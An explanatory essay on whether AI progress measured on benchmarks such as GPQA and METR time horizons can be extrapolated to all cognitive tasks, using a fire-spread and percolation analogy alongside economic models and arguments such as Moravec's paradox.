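# Extrapolating AI progress from some tasks to all of them: the fire-spread analogy and its limits

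## From benchmark scores to all cognitive tasks: what is being extrapolated

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from measurements of a fairly small set of tasks, mostly in software, mathematics and question answering. They often end with a claim about work in general, such as that AI systems will be able to do most desk work by a certain year. AI systems have improved quickly on the measured tasks, but forecasters disagree about how much they can infer from this about other tasks.

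Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2023 experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA and the best model scored 39%, but the best models passed the experts within roughly a year. By May 2026 GPQA was useless for ranking the leading models, and an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it clearly saturated (*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026).

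A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of statistical error, which they deliberately set wide for large tests. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. They count saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 of the error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. However, the index measures only how close the top scores are, and they can also be close when they are low, which the paper calls stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks are not necessarily all solved.

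The forecasts are about cognitive tasks, which a person could do with thought and a computer, without physical work, such as drafting a contract or reconciling accounts. A common shorthand is "anything you can do remotely". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner points out how blurry the boundary is. A senior laboratory scientist can advise a junior colleague over a video call, so the advice counts as cognitive, but it draws on decades of handling equipment.

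Some cognitive tasks are verifiable, meaning their results can be checked quickly, easily and reliably. Checking a sudoku takes seconds, much less time than solving it, whereas a new diet takes years to test even though it can be proposed in a minute. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives both examples and breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. Tasks that don't meet these criteria differ widely from one another, and *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into verifiable and hard-to-verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens.

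Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the system itself typically works several times faster than the person. The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best systems takes to double, so if it goes from one hour in January to two hours in May, the doubling time is four months. For METR's series, Margondai and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speeding-up in 2024. A more recent press summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon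 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives four months.

Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The term "jagged frontier" for this comes from an experiment with GPT-4 and 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first reported in the 2023 working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. On work within the model's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality than those without it. On work outside those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct, even though the two kinds of work had looked about equally difficult.

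That experiment measured people with AI help. The term has since come to mean the uneven boundary between what AI itself does well and badly, among tasks that people find about equally hard. Toner, who credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it, gives a 2024 example in which models that answered around half of the GPQA questions correctly struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

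### Along a trend and across tasks

A broad forecast combines two inferences that need different evidence. The first projects a trend forward on the same tasks. If the best systems have a 10-hour horizon on software tasks and it doubles every four months, they will have an 80-hour horizon in a year. The second extends results from tasks that people have measured to tasks that nobody has. A forecaster makes this second inference when they assume that systems with an 80-hour horizon in programming will also have one in negotiating a merger.

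Extrapolation along a trend can fail because, as METR notes, the early part of a curve that will later flatten looks just like exponential growth, so past data are little help in finding where a ceiling might be. But this kind of extrapolation has a track record, and we can check it by waiting a year. Waiting helps much less in checking an extrapolation from some tasks to all of them, because there will still be no score for the merger. METR does not extrapolate to all tasks from its own numbers. It says on its page that a 2-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

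Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks a system was not trained for, caused by training on others, could justify the step. For example, a model trained mainly to program might also get better at writing articles. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article from survey data. The result was so bad that he would rather have started again, but he blamed the model's data analysis, its graphs and its lack of information about his preferences more than its prose. Better programming would fix some of these problems, but it would not obviously give the model the taste that the article also needed. Newsroom America reports that the central open question about METR's results is how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

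Progress could also be broad without any transfer if developers trained systems separately on each kind of work. The spread of ability would then depend on where developers found it possible and worthwhile to build the training.

### How tasks get into benchmarks

Benchmark builders do not draw their tasks at random from all cognitive tasks. For good reasons, they choose tasks that they can score and that separate the systems they are comparing. If they did sample at random, the average trend in the sample would estimate the average trend across all cognitive tasks, with a calculable error.

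Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of his five properties, which make tasks easy to score, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide drawn from work on Terminal Bench, Bercovich (2026) asks for tasks that are "correct, solvable, verifiable, well-specified, and hard for interesting reasons". Terminal Bench tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools. This is sound advice for building a test, but if everyone follows it, benchmarks will leave out most tasks with vague goals or slow results.

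Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured the resulting skew. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked. The tasks are concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" group of occupations, which has 7.6% of US employment. Some mismatch is expected, because total employment includes nurses, roofers and cooks, whose work is largely physical. But largely digital work is also underrepresented. The study estimates that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital, yet management gets 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work gets 0.3%. The benchmark tasks hardly ever involve dealing with other people, which is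 part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience".

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), finds similar gaps using a taxonomy drawn from psychology. It divides human cognition into ten faculties and reports useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in coverage for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

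A skewed sample biases an estimate if whatever skews it is related to what is being estimated. That is probably true of AI benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for developers to train on. Tasks that are easy to score would then be more likely to appear in benchmarks, and AI would also improve faster on them, so benchmark scores would rise faster than performance across all cognitive tasks. Adding more benchmarks of the same sort would not correct this, because it would make the estimate more precise only for scorable tasks.

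AI may still be good at tasks that nobody has scored. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when a test meant to keep out bots blocks an agent. They also gave an agent a task from outside the usual sample: building a simple iPhone app and getting it published in Apple's App Store, which required forms, a privacy policy and a review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. Because this was a single run of one task, it shows that such success is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

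The need to separate systems also skews the sample of tasks. A test can't rank systems if they all score zero or all get full marks, so builders look for tasks that current systems can nearly do, and move on when systems catch up. METR had enlarged its task suite by early 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. A low score on a new benchmark therefore partly reflects the builder's choice of difficulty. The steep climb that tends to follow probably does too, since the tasks just out of reach are the ones systems are most likely to master next. Tasks far out of reach show no such climb, and few benchmarks cover them.

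### Gaps in level and gaps in rate

If AI does lag on the unmeasured tasks, the lag can take two forms with very different consequences. A gap in level means that AI is worse at these tasks than at the measured ones at a given date. A gap in rate means that it improves at them more slowly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best systems have a horizon of 10 hours on the leading kind of task, doubling every 4 months, and a horizon of 12 minutes on a lagging kind, which is 50 times shorter. The lagging horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach 10 hours. This takes about 23 months if it also doubles every 4 months, and about 68 months if it doubles every 12 months.

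| Kind of task | Today | After about 23 months | After about 68 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, doubles every 4 months | 10 hours | about 500 hours | over a million hours |
| Lagging, doubles every 4 months | 12 minutes | 10 hours | about 25,000 hours |
| Lagging, doubles every 12 months | 12 minutes | about 44 minutes | 10 hours |

With equal rates the lagging kind stays 50 times behind for good, but the delay is always the same 23 months. With unequal rates the gap widens the whole time. It stands at nearly 700 times after 23 months, and at more than 100,000 times by the date when the lagging kind finally gets to 10 hours. (The million-hour entry, some 600 years of full-time work, is also a reminder that nobody should run a trend that far. In May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.)

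The wait equals the lagging kind's doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gap, so it is usually more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the gap. Estimating the gap at 50 when it is really 100 makes the forecast wrong by one doubling, which is 4 months in the equal-rates case. With a gap of 50, assuming a doubling time of 4 months when it is really 8 makes the forecast wrong by 23 months. A list of things AI does badly today is therefore weaker evidence of a long delay than it looks, unless we also know something about how fast AI is improving at them.

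At least one real case is close to the equal-rates row. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that time horizons for operating a computer by sight, clicking and typing as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but growing at about the same rate, which was then roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, a 50-fold gap is a delay of a little under three years.

The table leaves out a third possibility, that some tasks need something current methods do not provide. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from experience after release, as a new employee does on the job. Margondai and colleagues list it among the lasting human advantages and note that models updated on one thing after another tend to lose earlier knowledge. If a kind of task depends on such an ability, its horizon may rise slowly and then stop, and doubling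 times from other tasks will not predict when it rises again. That would depend on a research advance, which might come next year or much later. In the fire analogy, the missing ability is a gap that the fire may or may not cross, whereas wet ground only slows it.

The evidence therefore has to show whether the unmeasured tasks differ from the measured ones in current performance, in rate of improvement, or in needing something that current methods lack. A single poor result is compatible with all three. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements to include more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This result establishes a gap in performance on one date. Systems a year away from a useful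 design and systems that will never produce one with present methods would both have scored zero. Telling them apart would require repeated tests of the same kind of work, graded finely enough to register a nearly useful design.

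## The picture of a fire spreading through uneven terrain

A grass fire races through dry ground, creeps through damp ground and stops at a firebreak unless a spark carries it over. Someone who has watched it only on dry ground knows how fast it went there and has to guess at the rest. A forecaster who has scores for programming but none for negotiating a merger is in much the same position. (A well-known essay, *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses fire for a different purpose. Its subject is what makes people react to a danger.)

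### What each part stands for

The burnt ground is the set of tasks that AI already does well, and the fuel is training data and easily obtained feedback. Verifiable tasks have plenty of fuel because, as Karpathy notes in a blog post, a system can practise them repeatedly and get an automatic reward for each attempt. On other tasks, he writes, ability has to come from generalisation or weaker methods such as imitation.

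Damp ground stands for work where feedback comes slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of running a café in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He says that if an AI learned to run a café profitably the way models learned mathematics, by trying over and over, it would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real work, which limits how fast it can learn, as he explains in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

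Wind stands for money and computing power, which speed up progress on many tasks at once, but wind can also drop. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between the AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski says that spending on computing clusters cannot keep growing exponentially beyond 2030 unless something quite extreme happens. Partly for this reason, he thinks that if AI that outperforms people at almost everything has not arrived by then, it is much less likely to arrive in any given later year.

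A firebreak is an ability that current methods do not provide, however much fuel and wind there is. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay by the software engineer Steve Newman, describes one that developers have already crossed. Earlier models could not sustain a long chain of reasoning, and making them larger did not fix this. OpenAI's o1 could, because OpenAI trained it with a new method.

Transfer to similar tasks is like flame creeping from one tuft of grass to the next, while transfer to a distant kind of task is like a flying spark. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) expect a model trained further on emails to get better at copywriting too, but not at mathematical proofs or driving. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says that getting better at programming can improve a model's general reasoning. He adds that there is evidence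 of some transfer and that he would like a lot more.

### The fire on a grid

Percolation theory, which studies when scattered pieces join into a connected whole, makes part of this picture exact. In a large square grid, each cell is flammable with probability p, independently of the others. The fire starts in the flammable cells along the left edge and spreads from each burning cell to any flammable cell directly above, below, left or right of it. Whether it reaches the right edge depends almost entirely on whether p is above a threshold of about 0.593. Below the threshold, the flammable cells form separate patches, and the fire burns out in the patches where it started. Above it, one patch stretches across the grid.

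| | p = 0.55 | p = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable cells on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 | about 550,000 | about 630,000 |
| Average number of flammable neighbours per cell | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Does the fire cross? | almost never | almost always |

An observer near the left edge would struggle to tell these two grids apart, because in both the fire has plenty to burn and the burnt area grows for a long time.

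The observer learns little from the fire's speed either. If each cell took a second to catch instead of a minute, the fire would move sixty times as fast but burn the same cells in the end, because its reach depends only on how the cells connect. Speed does carry a little information about p, since flames have to make more detours when p is low. But an observer who doesn't know how long a cell takes to catch can't tell whether a fire is slow because p is low or because each cell catches slowly. Similarly, a time horizon that doubles every four months on software tasks shows that AI is improving quickly at software, but not whether that progress will spread to management or law.

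Picking cells at random and checking whether they can burn would help more. By the usual standards of statistical testing, telling p = 0.55 from p = 0.63 takes a random sample of about 300 cells. Benchmarks contain far more tasks than that, but their builders choose tasks they can score, which is like sampling only where the grass is dry.

The threshold is sharp only on a large grid. On a grid of ten cells by ten, the fire often crosses at p = 0.55 and often fails to cross at p = 0.63. If cognitive work consists of a few dozen broad kinds of task rather than millions of separate ones, the spread of AI progress depends more on luck and less on the threshold.

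The grid's bare cells are also placed at random, but a missing ability would leave many cells bare at once, because every task that needs it would fail. A bare strip one cell wide from top to bottom stops the fire even at p = 0.9. If continual learning is such a strip, success on thousands of tasks that do not need it is no evidence about the tasks on the far side.

Sparks work in the opposite direction, and even rare ones can matter. Suppose p is below the threshold and each burning cell throws, on average, s sparks that land on random flammable cells elsewhere. If each spark sets off a patch of S cells on average, that patch throws sS new sparks, and the fire can keep going if sS is greater than 1. This average counts large patches more heavily because sparks are more likely to land in them. With S at 100, just over one successful spark per hundred burnt cells is enough. Occasional transfer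 between distant kinds of work could therefore be enough for broad progress, if each new foothold lets AI spread to many similar tasks.

### Percolation in neural networks and across an economy

Researchers have used percolation to explain why some abilities appear abruptly in neural networks. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on an artificial language. The language's rules limit which descriptions can go with which things. Each pairing a network learns is a link between a thing and a description. The paper proposes that the network starts to follow the general rule when enough links form one large connected component.

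With |E| things and |K| descriptions, a large connected component forms at on the order of √(|E||K|) links. The formula follows from a standard argument about random links. If each possible link exists with probability q, a thing has about q|K| descriptions and a description has about q|E| things. Following links from a thing to its descriptions and on to other things multiplies the number of things reached by about q²|E||K| each time. The component keeps growing if that product exceeds 1, so the critical q is 1/√(|E||K|). Multiplying by the |E||K| possible pairs gives √(|E||K|) links. With 1,000 things and 4,000 descriptions, that is about 2,000 of 4 million possible links. A network could acquire a general rule after training on a tiny share of the cases the rule covers, and show little sign of it just before that point.

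A network's size can matter as well as its data. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes a graph whose nodes are heuristic models, roughly the rules of thumb that a network could form. A larger network can form more of them, including some that a small network cannot form no matter how many examples it sees. A gap that looks permanent in a small network may therefore close in a larger one.

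*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general idea that a capability appears exactly when a graph of learned regularities percolates. It also notes that a smooth total can hide abilities that switch on one at a time. A smooth trend in a benchmark average therefore does not rule out thresholds on future tasks.

All three works are about pieces of knowledge inside a network. None of them estimates p for kinds of office work, and the researchers wrote the rules of the artificial language themselves. The works make the mechanism plausible but don't show which side of the threshold the economy is on.

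The economic model of Farboodi and colleagues is closer to the fire, because in it automation spreads from task to task. Machines' output on task i per unit of capital is f_i × A_i^η, where A_i is the amount of data useful for the task, f_i is how readily data turn into ability at that task, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to data diminish. Firms automate the task when machines become cheaper than people. A_i is a weighted sum of the data from all tasks, where the weight W(i,j) measures how useful data from task j are for task i.

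Farboodi and colleagues call an economy connected if data can spill over from any task to any other through a chain of intermediate tasks. They prove that a connected economy moves towards full automation in the long run, whatever data it starts with. Without spillovers, the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. Full automation still follows if σ is at most 1/η. If σ is higher, capital can keep flowing to the tasks that already have the most data, while people continue to do the rest.

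Automation can take a very long time to reach the remaining tasks. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. Farboodi and colleagues also study an economy with a densely linked core of sectors and a weakly linked periphery. The core automates first, and how long the periphery takes to follow depends partly on how slowly data flow out of the core. It also depends on the links inside the core, because strong links make it more profitable to keep investing there. Rapid progress in the core can therefore delay progress elsewhere, which is a stronger reason than the grid provides for caution about extrapolating from some tasks to all of them.

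In other respects, spread is easier in the model than on the grid. The model's basic version has no level of data below which machines are useless, so only a complete lack of links could act as a firebreak. People also generate data about a task by doing it, so damp ground dries out by itself. This assumes that someone records the work in a form a system can learn from, which is much easier for a call centre than for a conversation in a corridor. Farboodi and colleagues think that tasks AI cannot yet perform at all may just have a "cold start" problem, which specially made training data could eventually solve.

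### Floods, horses and widening skills

The best-known rival picture comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, which describes human competence as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers are a flood slowly rising over this landscape. The flood had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

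In the flood analogy, each task is described only by its height. If the water rises at a steady rate, the delay between two tasks depends only on the difference in their heights. The flood therefore represents gaps in level, with a single rate of progress for all tasks. The fire also represents gaps in rate and places that progress never reaches by present methods. If AI turned out to be improving at about the same rate on every kind of task, the flood would be the better picture, because the fire's extra parts would be unnecessary. Economists use height too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which AI picks apples up to a certain height.

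Benson-Tilsen and Demski also use a water analogy in their dialogue, where they disagree about what is driving AI progress. Demski compares the progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam whose height nobody can judge well. Benson-Tilsen replies that the recent rise came from another dam upstream, the stock of human-written data, and that this dam is now fully open. On that view, the cause of the rise gives no reason to expect it to continue. Demski answers that the water already released could burst a further dam, because AI that only combined existing human ideas well would speed up research.

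Benson-Tilsen compares AI progress to horses pulling a carriage. If the number of horses doubles from one to two to four to eight, it does not follow that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but engineers had to invent other technologies first. A long, steady trend in AI could likewise depend on a series of inventions, each arriving about when the previous one reached its limits. It would then be reasonable to expect more progress, but hard to say when the next firebreak will be crossed, since that depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

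In 2021 language models could write short pieces of code but were unreliable at arithmetic, and since then they have acquired one skill after another that they used to lack. Some people still talk as if AI will get better at programming and mathematics and otherwise stay as it is. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why AI should stop gaining new skills now.

Still, we can't tell from the widening how far it will go. On the grid, the burnt area keeps growing for a long time both at p = 0.55 and at p = 0.63.

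### Limits of the picture

Unlike patches of grass, tasks have no visible neighbours. In *The Shape of AI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick asks how AI can be superhuman at differential medical diagnosis and very good at hard mathematics, yet bad at running a vending machine. If tasks were arranged by how difficult people find them, the fire would have reached the vending machine long ago. To use the fire for forecasting, we would need a map of which tasks are close together for AI. The main way to draw one is to see which tasks improve together, so we would have the map only after the progress we wanted to forecast.

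Thane Ruthenis doubts that the tasks AI can do form a connected region. In *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post that adapts an idea from Cole Wyeth, he argues that language models can solve only problems whose solutions appear in their training data and problems very close to those. On this view, a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even if any person who can do the first can also do the second. If he is right, the fire hardly spreads. Developers have instead lit a very large number of separate fires, which look like a single front from a distance.

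A later result in mathematics is reason to doubt the strong form of this claim. Ord discusses how AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, so the model cannot have been reproducing a solution from its training data. Ruthenis had said that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. But mathematics is very dry ground, because proofs can be checked. Ruthenis separately predicts that training on checkable problems will not carry over much to other domains, and a mathematical result is poor evidence about that.

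The grid also has edges, but nobody knows the extent of "all cognitive tasks". Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that the full extent of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. His main example is self-driving cars. A car has to keep to its lane before its developers can learn about windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter fire crews. Pranksters disabled some cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, which Newman had not seen anyone anticipate, and one car stopped in wet concrete. The estimate of the remaining work kept growing even though progress was rapid.

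Chess misled people in a similar way. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, then found methods that had little to do with thinking in general. In *AI is Racing Forward*, Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every other event too, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. All four sports could be won with a plan prepared in advance, so the robot's success in them was narrower evidence than it had seemed.

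These examples show that a count of solved tasks can mislead, but they do not show that much remains for AI to master. Newman calls his argument suggestive, not a proof. A reader's comment below his essay objects that several of the tasks he lists as beyond AI, such as troubleshooting an underperforming team, mainly require access. A system that could read the team's emails and messages might already do well, so the task may be untested rather than beyond AI. Ord leaves open whether, after AI masters the current benchmarks, one more layer of ability will remain or ten.

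Unlike a grass fire, AI progress has people deciding where to add fuel. Farboodi and colleagues report that companies hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce training data, and that developers build virtual offices, with an email inbox and a chat program, where a system can practise a whole job. The share of tasks that AI can learn therefore depends partly on how much developers will spend. Work that employs millions of people may attract this investment even if its feedback is slow, while easier but obscure work waits. Demski compares research on AI abilities to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which developers can fix one shortcoming after another without needing a general solution. This is a good reason not to treat AI's current limits as final, though it doesn't show how long each shortcoming will take to fix.

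Tasks also differ from cells in that AI can partly succeed at them. According to MIT Sloan, the preliminary findings in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, from MIT's FutureTech lab, draw on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output. The models studied did a minimally sufficient job, with no edits needed, on roughly 50% to 75% of text-based tasks. Their success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. Because this decline is so gradual, there is no clear fire front, and a gain of seven points in reliability multiplies the length at which AI succeeds half the time by about ten. Whether a task counts as burnt then depends heavily on the success rate we require, which might be 50% for a first draft and well over 99% for a payroll.

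A large fire creates wind that helps it spread faster, and AI may similarly accelerate its own progress by speeding up AI research. The grid leaves out this feedback because its cells catch fire at a fixed pace.

The picture's most serious weakness is that it can explain any outcome. Whether AI improves slowly or quickly at management, someone can say afterward that the ground there was wet or dry to match. The picture yields a prediction only if someone says beforehand which ground is wet, and gives a reason other than AI's present performance there. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists possible reasons, including how much training data a domain has and how expensive it is to get a reward signal for a task. These can be estimated even for work that no AI has attempted.

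*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* comes close to such a commitment. It describes a slow scenario in which reasoning models keep producing impressive benchmark results, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right and wrong answers. This scenario would be wrong if models improved as quickly at troubleshooting a failing team as at programming, even though developers had found no easy way to score the troubleshooting. In that case, slow feedback would not be the wet ground that slows the fire.

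## Arguments about which tasks will lag

Most unmeasured tasks have no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters try to infer from a task's nature how hard it will be for AI. Some gave dates with their conclusions, and a few of those dates have already come.

### Extrapolation and first principles

In his March 2025 essay, Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, compares extrapolating from what AI can do and how quickly that has changed with reasoning from first principles about how difficult a task is. The first-principles approach uses the brain's computing power, the available training data and the cost of a reward signal (feedback on how good an attempt was). He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do a little, but that first principles are much better for tasks it cannot do at all or does very poorly.

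His reason is that people who extrapolate tend to expect future AI to be a better version of present AI. In an influential 2013 paper on automation, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for, but language models now do many tasks that nobody wrote rules for. Trends also don't help much when scores are near the bottom of a scale. If every system scores close to zero on a test of remote work, a straight line through the scores may suggest that success is centuries away, but benchmark scores rarely follow straight lines.

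Erdil's alternative treats the brain as proof that a task is possible. For any cognitive task a person can do, he lists resources that should be enough for a neural network to do it:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second while running, a rough estimate for the brain
- about 10²⁴ operations of training, which is the brain's rate multiplied by the billion seconds a person lives before the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in over that time
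- a training algorithm as good as the brain's

For most tasks, developers can already supply everything except the algorithm. The human genome shows that a good algorithm fits in much less than 100 megabytes, and physical limits suggest that evolution found it with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations of search. Erdil assumes that the total search developers need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have done so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. If their cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

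The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is a bound on evolution's search, not an estimate of it. With a limit of 10³⁹, the same calculation gives 33%. The estimate also leaves a substantial chance of slow progress. A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated.

The calculation treats all tasks alike, though, so we can't use it to predict the order in which AI will master them. For that, we need to know where the brain's algorithms are much better than AI's.

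### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was recent and seemed difficult only because people were bad at it.

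Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that genes cannot store what a person knows, because the genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections hold something like 100 million megabytes. Genes can only specify how the brain is built and how it learns. Evolution therefore improved the brain's learning algorithms, especially for skills that are both old and valuable for reproduction, such as vision and movement. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when nobody else is, so evolution did not refine it much until human culture took off.

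Erdil adds that skills refined by evolution can be recognised by how little people differ in them. Nearly everyone is about equally good at walking, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. He therefore expects AI to take over a task earlier if the best people far outperform the typical person after the same amount of training, though he treats this as one signal among several.

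In December 2024 he predicted early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art forms such as novels and music, and much of high-level management. He expected AI to help managers more than replace them, because training data are scarce and companies have social and legal reasons to keep a person in charge. He expected AI to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons because that work needs dexterity.

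Two years later, mathematics and software have indeed moved fastest. This only weakly supports the evolutionary argument, because results in both fields are also unusually easy to check. Management would be a better test. People vary greatly in how well they run large organisations, so if the evolutionary argument is right, AI should improve at management early. But strategies are hard to check, so if ease of checking matters more, that improvement should come late.

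In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it and that it comes from an unrepresentative selection of tasks. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the tasks that remain, the ones that are hard for people therefore seem easy for AI, and vice versa. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Early reasoning programs did well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, but law and science also require common sense.

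The selection problem weakens the popular version of the paradox more than Erdil's. He believes that what is hard for people tends to be hard for AI, once we allow for evolution having refined some skills more than others. Narayanan's example of computer vision is a stronger objection. Vision is an old, highly refined skill, so the paradox implies that AI should have found it hard, yet AI's ability to recognise objects improved sharply around 2012. The paradox's clearest contrast is between thinking and physical skill, so it is little help in ranking desk tasks by how hard they are for AI.

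### Scarce data

AI systems make up for weaker learning algorithms by training on far more examples than a person ever sees, so we should expect them to lag on tasks with few examples. For example, software engineers have published huge amounts of code, but managers leave much less of a record of how they make decisions.

Dwarkesh Patel applied this argument to computer use in a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. Language models could learn from the internet, but developers had no comparable record of people using a screen and mouse. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Practice is also slow, because an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task correctly.

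The usual reply is that developers can create the data by paying people to produce examples or by having AI generate them. Computer use offers some evidence for this. In the Epoch AI figures given earlier, its time horizons were far shorter than METR's headline ones but growing about as fast. A shortage of data seems to have put computer use behind without slowing its progress. That may not hold for all work, since an hour of screen recording is much cheaper to collect than an example of a five-year business strategy.

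### Results that are slow or costly to check

When a task is easy to check, developers can train AI on it with reinforcement learning, the repeated practice with automatic rewards described earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that easy checking also helps the trained AI while it works. An AI can write tests for its own program, run them and fix whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks this matters more than the help in training. In his view, tasks that developers can score but the AI cannot check for itself are much closer to hard-to-check tasks than to the ones AI does best.

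He had underestimated the effect. On software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he estimated that the 50% time horizon in early 2026 was about 20 times as long as on METR's task suite. He had expected it to be 4 times as long. He also set AI to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor.

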